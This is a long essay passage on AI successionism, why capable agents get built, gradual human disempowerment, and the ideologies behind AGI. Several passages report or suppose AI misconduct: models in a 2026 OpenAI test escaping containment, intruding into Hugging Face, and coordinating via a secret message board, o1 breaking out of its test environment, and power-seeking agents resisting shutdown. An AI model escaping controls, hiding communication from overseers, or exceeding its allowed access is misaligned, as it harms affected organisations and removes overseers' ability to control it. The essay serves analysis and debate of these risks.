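Defenders of succession could reply that human values have already changed enormously. Sutton told Patel that children will still come up with values that seem strange to their grandparents, and asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. Patel thought not, but said that parents can still teach their children to be honest. Someone who believes in objective moral truths could instead reply that a more intelligent mind might discover some we have missed, just as it might discover new mathematics. Its conduct would then look wrong to us because we were mistaken.

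That may be so, but we would need a way to tell a mind that had made a moral discovery from one that had merely become good at persuading us. Kulveit mentions characters played by ChatGPT's 4o model that got users to depend on them emotionally and campaign for AI rights. Few people would want that model to run the future. A mind might also discover a moral truth and not want to act on it.

Yudkowsky's extreme conclusion is not certain either, and is most plausible for a mind that pursues a few goals with unlimited power. Language models have learned a great deal about what people value, which seemed much harder to achieve in 2009, but knowing what people value is different from caring about it. The argument is strongest against Sutton, who would accept whatever minds emerge. It is weaker against Shiller, whose successors would fall in love and appreciate mathematics because people had designed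 them to, but he needs a method of designing minds that nobody has yet.

### Favouring our own kind

Shiller suspects that most resistance to his conclusion is bias. People once thought their own race or sex deserved special treatment, and he sees attachment to one's own species as the same sort of mistake.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism in "The Human Prejudice", which appeared after his death in 2006. Racists usually claim that some fact about the other race justifies treating its members worse, and that claim fails under examination. People who save a stranger because he is human are not claiming that humans matter most to the universe. Williams thought nothing matters to the universe, because it has no point of view. We judge what is important from within human life, and caring about other people is part of that life. He imagined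 wise and well-meaning aliens who decided, after fair consideration, that the world would be better if they removed us. Williams thought "Which side are you on?" would be the right question for anyone who accepted their reasoning and wanted to help them.

The best reply on the successors' behalf is that a racist can ask that question too. Williams needs to explain why loyalty to humanity is respectable when loyalty to a race is not. Part of the explanation may be that humanity includes everyone with whom we have so far been able to share a language, make agreements and raise children. If we could do most of that with artificial minds, excluding them would be harder to justify. And preferring our own survival would not justify torturing or ignoring machines that could suffer.

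The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered another reason to keep humanity that does not depend on taking sides. In "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011), he argued that we have reason to preserve particular valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Someone who would destroy a good painting to put a slightly better one on the same canvas values only the amount of beauty on the wall, not the painting itself. Shiller's argument treats lives the same way, as places where well-being occurs.

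Shiller says it is hard to see what is valuable in us that artificial beings could not also have, except that we are natural, which he thinks is an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen would reply that this assumes too much. A copy of the painting might have every good quality of the original, but we would still have reason to keep the original. Cohen allowed that a large enough gain can outweigh this reason, and he made an exception for injustice. Shiller could therefore accept Cohen's principle and say that a permanent utopia would be a large enough gain. He would then have to show that we can't get most of that gain without giving up humanity.

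### Improvement without replacement

Evolution is a less helpful guide here than people who favor AI successors tend to suppose. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition* places AI among the few great changes in the history of life, such as the appearance of complex cells and animal societies. In these transitions, existing beings combined into larger ones and divided the work. Complex cells did not replace bacteria, nor did social insects replace solitary ones. But coexistence is not guaranteed. The Neanderthals, whom Sutton mentions in his interview, survive only as a small fraction of some people's DNA.

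Some people would rather change humanity than replace it. Altman wrote in a 2017 blog post, discussed in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, that people could either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. He has since written that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them". Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject AI successors but still want posthuman versions of themselves to supersede our species. Merging therefore avoids replacement only for those who want it and can get it. Merged people might supersede anyone who refused, much as separate machines would.

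Shiller thinks building new minds would be easier than repairing ours, because we did not evolve to be easy to fix. He also points out that people will always need food and space. He may be right about both, but resources would matter less to his argument if AI made everyone as rich as many of its supporters expect, because supporting humanity would then take only a tiny share of the economy.

Humanity also has little need to hurry. Kulveit writes that people are still far from the limits of how wise they could become, individually and together, and that a wiser humanity might one day choose some kind of handover after proper reflection. Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If a successor civilisation could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to make sure it would be conscious and have good values would shorten its history by a millionth. Dietrich worries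 that nature will wipe us out before we build our replacements, which is a reason not to wait forever. But natural disasters that severe are so rare that they give us little reason to take risks this decade.

### Why the view spreads

Kulveit's essay is mainly about why people come to believe in succession. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they also want to think of themselves as good. They fear that progress will make them obsolete, and they don't like to be on the losing side of history. These beliefs and wishes conflict, and people closer to the work feel the conflict more strongly. Kulveit expects ideas that relieve it to spread whether or not they are true. The successor view relieves it very well because it turns a possible catastrophe into an achievement and the people who might cause it into heroes. The accelerationist movement has given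 the view a wider audience.

He considers the view false and dangerous, but he does not claim that his account of its popularity proves this. People can hold a true belief for bad reasons, so showing that a belief is false requires examining the belief itself. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said he discovered the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable source of chemistry, but Kekulé was right about the ring.

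An explanation like Kulveit's can still change how much weight we give to other people's opinions. If engineers would find the successor view attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that many of them hold it is weak evidence for it. The same applies to its opponents, since creatures that evolved to survive would probably find reasons to reject their own replacement even if it were a good idea. The tension Kulveit describes also doesn't explain where the arguments came from. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when there was no frontier AI industry whose workers needed to ease their consciences.

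## The case that the pull itself makes the dangers hard to avoid

Better institutions, faster cures and worthy artificial successors would all require machines that can do many kinds of work, make plans, understand their own situation and act without waiting for instructions. Some people think these qualities would also make a machine dangerous, so developers could not get the benefits without the danger. An agent that runs a drug trial from start to finish has to raise money, persuade hospitals and find ways round obstacles. If its aims were wrong, it could use the same skills against the people trying to stop it.

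Many things are useful and dangerous for the same reason. Petrol is both because it burns easily, but people have learned to store it safely. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains why AI might be harder to contain than a fuel or a poison. Nuclear contamination spreads without trying to, but a capable agent with the wrong goal might try to gain money, computing power and influence, and to stop people from switching it off, because these help with almost any goal.

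### Three incentives to build planners

Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. That model is good enough for them to see what they would gain from power over people. He asks why anyone would build such systems when less worrying ones might be enough.

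Carlsmith thinks the main reason to build AI systems that can plan and understand their situation is that they would be useful. Launching a product, winning an election and running an experiment all involve choosing steps by where they will lead, often in circumstances nobody has met before. A machine that couldn't do this would leave a lot of valuable work undone. Understanding the situation also helps, since an agent negotiating a contract needs to know who has the authority to sign it. But Carlsmith warns that people are often wrong about which abilities a task requires. Self-driving cars, for example, manage with very little of the broad understanding of the world that one might have expected them to need.

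The available techniques may also push developers towards building systems that plan. If flammable wood were the only cheap material, carpenters would have an incentive to make flammable tables, even if their customers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate a thousand small tasks may be to train one general system that can plan and then adapt it to each task. Carlsmith adds that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of its circumstances when training it on huge amounts of internet text. Developers have since built most of their products by training one large model on text and adapting it, so the incentive to build general systems that plan looks stronger now than in 2021.

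Finally, planning might emerge without anyone intending it. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, but it eventually produced animals that plan. Training that rewards only good predictions of text might likewise produce a system that plans, and its makers might not be able to tell. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as engineers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. That shows initiative, but o1's planning was hardly accidental, because OpenAI had trained it to work through hard problems.

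Carlsmith put the chance of strong incentives to build these systems at 80%, assuming people can build them. The claim about incentives is one of six in his estimate of the risk by 2070, and the probability of each claim assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
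| It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying his probabilities for the six claims gives about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He does not want readers to rely on either figure, since his low and high guesses for the claims give totals from about 1% to about 40%.

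Carlsmith's 5% estimate would rise only to 6.4% if strong incentives were certain. But demand for AI also affects the later claims in his argument. He expects the less responsible developers to use risky systems because they are profitable, and others to follow for fear of falling behind. He leaves a 20% chance that the incentives are weak, mostly because specialised systems might be able to do the same work without planning. He says he would find it a substantial comfort if they could.

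### Competition as natural selection

Carlsmith's argument is about what developers have reason to build. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition could fill the world with dangerous AI even if many developers built safe systems. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction.

Natural selection happens whenever individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. It doesn't require genes. Web browsers meet these conditions. Internet Explorer died out while Chrome spread, and Microsoft later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. AI systems meet them too. Companies adapt models to different purposes, base new models on old ones, and copy whichever designs sell.

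Hendrycks expects this process to favour "selfish" systems, meaning systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything. A cuckoo, for example, lays its egg in another bird's nest without any ill will towards that bird. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to an AI that helps engineers build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand, which pleases the engineers but leaves people with a little less control.

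In his clearest example, one company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may seldom break the law, but it has every option the first one has and a few more, so on average it will do better. Companies that see the results will copy the second company's approach. They will also stop checking their agents' work after months of finding nothing to correct.

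Even a small advantage could matter. Suppose agents with loose rules start as 1% of those in use, and the ratio of loose to strict agents rises by 10% a month. Loose agents would be half of the total after about four years and 99% after about eight. But if fines and wary customers made the ratio fall by 10% a month, loose agents would nearly disappear.

The result of selection depends on what customers and courts reward. People bred dogs from wolves by keeping the animals they could live with. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become very safe because everyone notices a crash. Selection is more worrying when the harm falls on outsiders or nobody can see it. Hendrycks points out that an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. He also accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent the competition his argument depends on.

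### When a state no longer needs its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people might lose control of their future even if no AI plotted against them. The paper argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

In their view, economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they cannot work without them. Wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60% of American output for more than a century. Firms need workers, who then have money to spend on what firms sell. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting or by boycotting a company, but this may work only because the institutions need them. Nobody knows whether it would work otherwise, because institutions have always needed people.

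Their account of the state shows how the process could work. A government now needs people to pay taxes, serve as police and soldiers, and staff its offices and courts. This need gave rulers a reason to educate the public and extend political rights.

The government starts using AI for ordinary reasons. Ministries want to save money, and generals fear that a rival's forces will react faster. A president may also like the idea of officials who take no bribes and form no factions. At this stage most citizens may be pleased, since services improve and crime falls.

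As AI does more of a country's work, the government gets more of its revenue from AI profits and less from people's earnings. It then has less financial reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and well educated. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives on something like oil revenue and can give the public less attention.

Next the government automates its police and army. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and they may mutiny if a ruler badly mistreats the population they come from. Machines under the ruler's control would not refuse. With enough surveillance, the government might also predict protests and prevent them.

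AI then takes over much of the work of drafting and interpreting laws, which become too complicated for people to follow without its help. Elections may continue, and politicians may still sign bills, but the politicians rely on AI to tell them what the bills mean. An oversight board that wants to check the AI's decisions has to ask another AI. By then the government would lose little by ignoring voters or taking away their rights.

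Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters might struggle to stop this even while their votes still counted, because companies grown rich from AI would lobby for more of it and AI would increasingly shape what voters read and believe. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worst, machines outbid them for land and energy, and they cannot meet their basic needs.

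The argument's weakest step is the claim that a state that no longer needs people will stop serving them. Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet democracies treat them generously, partly because they vote. But pensioners also have working children, and younger voters expect to grow old. Norway has remained a democracy despite earning enormous sums from oil, though it was a democracy before it found the oil and still needs Norwegians as soldiers, judges and taxpayers. These examples suggest that good institutions can survive when a state stops depending on people in one way, but no state has stopped depending on them in every way at once.

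*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A war or a financial crash could interrupt it. An interruption would preserve people's bargaining power only if it came before machines could do most of their jobs, and a crash might also make employers more eager to replace workers.

### Amodei on the prize

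Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agrees with much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that AI could earn trillions of dollars a year, and that such a "glittering" prize makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain AI at all. He calls this "the trap". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported on the essay when it came out in January, described this passage as his bleakest.

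He had recent American politics in mind. Anthropic had asked for limits on chip exports and for modest regulation, and policymakers had largely rejected both. Data centres already accounted for a substantial share of American economic growth, which gave the government and the largest technology companies a common interest in building more of them. He also thought technology companies had become reluctant to criticise the government.

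Earlier in the essay, Amodei says that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable", because the recipe for building it is simple and rival companies and authoritarian states would carry on. This view suits someone who sells AI better than his admission about the prize does, since Anthropic is competing for that prize. By November he was promising to take as long as safety required, so he evidently thought at least his own company could slow down.

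Amodei doesn't accept that capable agents are dangerous by nature. Pessimists argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and will then seek it everywhere. Amodei thinks they mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, models pick up many humanlike characters from their training text and do not single-mindedly pursue one goal. But he worries that some of their strange behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that this will matter more as they become more capable.

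He distinguishes the claim that people may be unable to resist building capable agents from the claim that such agents may be hard to make safe. Strong demand for agents would not be a disaster if engineers could align them reliably, but if they can't, it leaves engineers less time to learn how.

### Could tools provide the benefits?

A natural way to avoid these dangers would be to build only tool AI. Holden Karnofsky made an early case for this. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes it at length, then disputes it. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and leaves the driver free to ignore it. He thought an artificial general intelligence could work the same way and still be extremely useful.

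Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants the law to forbid AI systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes enforcing this ban with limits on computing power and strict legal liability. He would still allow strong systems that lack at least one of the three properties. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very good at one task but takes no action, and a driverless car acts by itself but can only drive.

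He thinks that without such a rule people will give control away. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* imagines a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, but too fast and with too much complexity for her to follow. Her role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". The AI is still nominally her tool, but she no longer judges what it proposes.

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a machine that would be built to understand the world and would have no goals. One part would propose theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Researchers could ask it why a disease spreads or which experiment to run next. It could also estimate the chance that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and block the action if that chance was too high.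 This second use assumes that other people will keep building agents.

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could consist of many separate services. Each would finish a limited job, such as translation, chip design or writing software, and hand over the result. Some services would help develop new ones, so AI could improve quickly without any single system having broad goals of its own.

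Carlsmith gives a similar example in which several systems do the work of a chief executive. One suggests plans, another predicts their effect on profits, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. None of them pursues profit, but together they form a system that plans for it. The advantage is that people can do some of the steps themselves and inspect what passes between the others. Carlsmith expects pressure to automate the human steps too, as people increasingly slow the system down.

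### Why tools tend to become agents

That pressure is half of Gwern's argument. As an AI gets better, keeping a person involved slows the work by a larger factor. Suppose an AI takes ten minutes to write a change to a program and an engineer takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the engineer would double the speed. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, each change takes eleven minutes with the engineer and one without her, so removing her makes the work eleven times as fast.

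She may also contribute less and less. For some years, a strong chess player who chose among a computer's suggestions could beat a computer playing alone. From around 2007, according to Gwern, the human partner's mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misplaced click.

The other half of the argument is that agents should learn more, because they can decide which data to study, which experiments to try and how long to think before answering, while a pure tool has to work with whatever people give it. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing but answer questions, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. But this assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, and people worry that it hasn't. The argument is also about success at the task and leaves out the harm an accident could do.

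Large language models complicate both sides of the argument over whether intelligence requires agency. They gained much of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything, so a great deal of intelligence can evidently develop without agency. But people wrote that text while pursuing their own goals, and Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early model trained only to predict text, could imitate an agent. Developers later found it fairly easy to turn such models into agents.

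Gwern's economic point is strongest where a few seconds decide who wins, as in share trading or air combat. It is weaker in medicine. If a trial takes three years, a scientist who spends a week checking the proposal delays the cure by less than 1%. Some of the benefits people care about most might therefore come from tools, with only a modest delay. However, Amodei's forecast of a century of medical progress in a decade relies on agents doing nearly everything biologists do.

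The products on sale in 2026 mostly support Gwern's view of what customers want. The leading developers still offer chatbots that answer questions, but they also sell agents that use a computer for the customer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and run software. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the obvious explanation that users want agents and selling them makes business sense. Amodei wrote in January that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI.

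Claude Code also shows how little now separates a tool from an agent. By default it asks permission before it changes files or runs most commands, but an impatient user can turn off many of these requests. The demand for such agents suggests that tools will become agents unless someone accepts the delay of waiting for human approval or the law requires it. It doesn't prove that tools couldn't have provided most of the value, because no government has made developers try to provide it with tools alone.

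### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models, with their safeguards reduced, could attack computer systems. The models got round controls that should have kept them off the internet, and they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a highly capable, unreleased research model. OpenAI acknowledges that the models communicated through channels it had not authorised and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks.

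The models do not seem to have been trying to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent was mapping what it could do and was fairly cautious about it. This is close to what we would expect from Carlsmith's argument, because access to other people's systems was a means to an ordinary goal. It is also compatible with Amodei's view that models misbehave in ways that no simple theory predicts.

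OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the Hugging Face break-in. The agent behaviour that led to it had appeared more than two months before, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and the company concluded that its alignment work had failed as much as its security had. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

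Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. They produced 91 pages, much of it about how the agents had worked together through a secret message board. The public depends mainly on OpenAI's own report for what happened in May and June.

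We can't infer from these tests how often agents in ordinary use will break into things, because OpenAI had asked these models to find security flaws and had loosened the restraints that its customers' models have. But the models got out using the same skills OpenAI was measuring, so a realistic test could be harmless only if the barriers held. A tool that only displayed a plan of attack might have planned just as well, and the attack would have reached Hugging Face only if a person had carried it out. But OpenAI would have learned much less about what its models could do by themselves.

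## The cultural pull, and the critics who deny that it is a necessity

Money and fear of rivals can't explain why anyone worked on neural networks, the design behind today's AI, in the decades when most computer scientists had given up on them. At a conference in London in 2015, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for that work, told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015).

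Other people are inspired by stories about thinking machines, or believe that technological growth is a duty or can't be stopped. Critics reply that these are only beliefs, and that AI companies benefit when the public mistakes them for facts.

### Curiosity and stories

Hinton was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. At a 1954 hearing about his security clearance, Oppenheimer said that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue afterwards about what to do with it. He was explaining why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded. In 1949 he and other government advisers had opposed a crash programme to build one, partly on moral grounds. In 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked certain to work. This made the bomb more interesting technically, though no less terrible.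 It also meant that the Soviet Union could probably build one, so rivalry may also explain why the opposition faded.

In 2015 Hinton didn't expect AI to arrive before 2070, so the danger he was setting aside seemed distant. He later told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", and he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about them. Researchers also can't train a frontier model unless someone else pays for the data centre. The pleasure of discovery helps explain why companies can find people to do the work, but not why investors fund it.

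The AI builders Musk, Amodei and Hassabis have all cited Iain Banks's Culture novels as a guiding vision, according to the newsletter Obsolete. In those books, people live in abundance and do much as they please, but machines called Minds run the civilisation and make the major decisions. An Anthropic slide from several years ago, which came to light in a lawsuit, describes a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Amodei has since called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, as Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. One phrase on an old slide is weak evidence of a plan, but it suggests what people at the company found exciting.

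The investor Joe Lonsdale thinks societies work towards the stories they tell about themselves. He links the hopeful science fiction of the last century to the space and digital ages, and later dystopias to a loss of faith in technology. Fiction leads some engineers to their careers. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, traced his interest in space to reading H. G. Wells. Frightening stories can also attract people to a technology. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how AI might destroy us, the year he helped found OpenAI.

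### Growth as a duty

Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, a16z, has invested in dozens of AI companies. In October 2023 he published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which he looks forward to 50 billion people living on Earth and other planets, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (2023). In passages that 404 Media quotes, he calls AI "our alchemy, our Philosopher's Stone" and says that slowing it down will lead to deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" to let people die when AI could have saved them.

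Delaying a cure has victims, but murder means killing on purpose, and a regulator who holds back a drug for another year of tests isn't trying to kill the patients waiting for it. By Andreessen's standard, taken literally, almost everyone would be guilty, including investors who put money into a photo-sharing app instead of malaria nets. His partial answer, quoted in Mother Jones, is that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic". He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while the rest goes to everyone else. That estimate is an average over past technologies and doesn't subtract the harm they did to bystanders, so we can't use it to judge whether a particular new technology is worth a risk of extinction.

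Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to derive a similar duty from physics. A pseudonymous writer called Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, start from a theory that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. On this theory, the universe favours living things because they do this. Intelligence does it faster, because a clever animal can find new food without waiting for its genes to change. Markets do it on a larger scale by moving money to the firms that use resources best, so the two writers count capitalism as a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation capture as much energy as it can.

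They also argue on practical grounds that regulation tends to backfire, because governments work from incomplete information and simple models of a very complicated economy. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. Likewise, if regulators make every firm behave alike, competition has less variation to select from.

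The laws of thermodynamics don't support a duty to build AI. One reader replied to the notes by imagining a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her body to nourish younger organisms. Nobody can break these laws, so a world that paused AI would obey them too. The argument about regulation is more serious, and resembles Hayek's case against central planning. It works best against officials who try to run a whole industry. A rule that forbids one dangerous practice leaves firms free to vary in everything else, and competition can correct a disastrous mistake only if somebody survives it.

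Accelerationists also disagree about who the growth is for. According to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ says the myth of Frankenstein* (2023), Andreessen thinks people will always be the masters of technology and complains that the myths of Frankenstein and the Terminator haunt our nightmares. Beff calls himself a post-humanist and expects intelligence to leave biology behind, a position close to the successor view.

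It is hard to say how much difference these ideas make. Investors who expect to profit from AI would invest in it without them. The ideas probably matter more in politics, because they let an investor who opposes regulation present himself as saving lives. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) observes that OpenAI also presents its work as an ethical task, though it talks about managing massive risks, while Andreessen talks about deaths caused by delaying AI.

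### Is the future already written?

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, remembers seeing the path to transformative AI "laid out ahead of us" and feeling a little frightened. He meant a specific trend, the scaling laws for AI models. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make a much bolder claim about all technology. They think that physical constraints and economic incentives have more or less fixed the course of civilisation, and that people can delay a technology that offers large advantages but can't give it up. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate every job.

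Part of their evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in America and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues also point to similar developments in societies that had no contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, taxes and a standing army, much as in Spain. They calculate that there was first enough computing power to train GPT-4 around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model two years later.

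These examples show that people tend to find an invention soon after it becomes possible, at least when many are looking for it. Hall and Héroult had learned the same chemistry and knew what cheap aluminium would be worth. The comparison with Mexico helps the argument less than it appears to, because the Aztecs had no iron tools, and people in the region put wheels on small figurines but not on carts. Even when separate civilisations made the same discoveries, they often made them thousands of years apart. If AI's arrival could vary by even twenty years, the difference might decide whether anyone learns to align it first.

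The theory is also hard to test. Barnett and colleagues say that countries could restrict nuclear power because they had coal and gas, and human cloning because it would take decades to produce benefits. They could explain almost any case of restraint by saying that the technology didn't offer a big enough advantage soon enough. The technologies that societies have held back need closer study.

Even if nobody could prevent full automation, that wouldn't mean anybody should hurry it. In *The inevitability fetish*, jodi7768 separates three claims that people often confuse: that we can't stop AI, that we shouldn't, and that we should extend it as fast as possible. Barnett and colleagues argue at length for the first. In *Water Above the Ocean*, keller accepts much of their determinism but complains that they spend only a paragraph and a half on why the result will be good. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*,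 thinks people can still influence which technologies come first, so that defences arrive before the dangers they protect against. Kulveit objects that humanity could become better at acting together, which would give it choices it doesn't have now.

Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. Venture capitalists like to hear that a product is bound to succeed, as *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* points out, and money then goes to the people who say so. The political theorist Langdon Winner, whom Butterick quotes in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thought a society is freest to choose before it has invested money in a technology and formed habits around it. Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic carried on because they thought others would, which is some evidence that the belief can fulfil itself. Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers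 to apply for jobs and "help accelerate the inevitable".

### Ideology and empire

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres deny that AGI was ever a natural goal for computer science. In a 2024 paper they attribute the goal to seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The oldest is transhumanism, the hope of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits. Gebru and Torres trace it to twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, explains that Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, reports of who funded whom, and histories of eugenics.

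Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas spread because rich believers fund companies and institutes, which then make AGI look like the obvious thing to work on. Fear of an AI apocalypse doesn't put these believers off, because they also expect a well-made AGI to bring utopia. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the fear makes them want to build AGI first. Gebru and Torres would prefer systems with a defined purpose, since engineers can't design adequate tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

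This account probably explains who started the race to build AI better than it explains who pays for it now. The early history fits it fairly well. DeepMind's first investors included Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, whom Gebru and Torres associate with these movements, and Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round. Bostrom, who describes his own background as transhumanist, told the same 2015 conference it would be tragic if people never developed machine intelligence to its full capacity. But if ideology were still the main cause, people outside these movements should be much less interested, and by 2026 Chinese developers and ordinary pension funds were investing in AI too. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working towards AGI don't share the ideology.

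The link Gebru and Torres draw to eugenics proves less than they suggest. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and people don't reject drug trials because of his role in statistics. Evidence of prejudice has to come from what people in AI say and do today. Gebru and Torres offer some, including support among these groups for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many scholars consider racist.

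Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) relies less on philosophy and more on interviews with dozens of current and former OpenAI employees. Hao, a journalist, compares AI companies to colonial empires. They take other people's writing and art as training data, pay workers in countries such as Kenya very little to label disturbing material, and claim land and water for data centres. In her view, the promise to benefit humanity makes this taking look generous, as the civilising mission did for empires. Her reporting is good evidence of how the companies behave. To show that the mission causes this behaviour, we would need evidence that firms without one treat workers better, and the history of the clothing industry suggests that they often don't.

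In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science writer Adam Becker describes a faith in salvation by technology, which holds that engineers can solve every problem, investors can have endless growth and believers can escape death. Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, also checks these promises against science, so his case doesn't depend only on why people believe them. He argues convincingly that a Mars colony would be miserable and dangerous. He also points out that exponential trends always end, but AI could still become dangerous before its progress does.

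### Doom as advertising

Soon after Coxon resigned in September 2026, Altman, Amodei and Musk all called for slower AI development. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction lets them avoid answering for harm their products already do. Critics had made similar complaints about the open letters of 2023. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), Meredith Whittaker noted that some of the main signatories ran the AI companies and could have paused development on their own.

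In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball is more concerned with authority. He thinks the industry has taught the public to see its leaders as geniuses who alone understand their machines, and therefore as the only people who can say how dangerous AI is or how to control it. Promises of salvation flatter these leaders as much as warnings of doom do. Ball suspects the leaders have come to believe the myth themselves, so his explanation does not require anyone to be lying.

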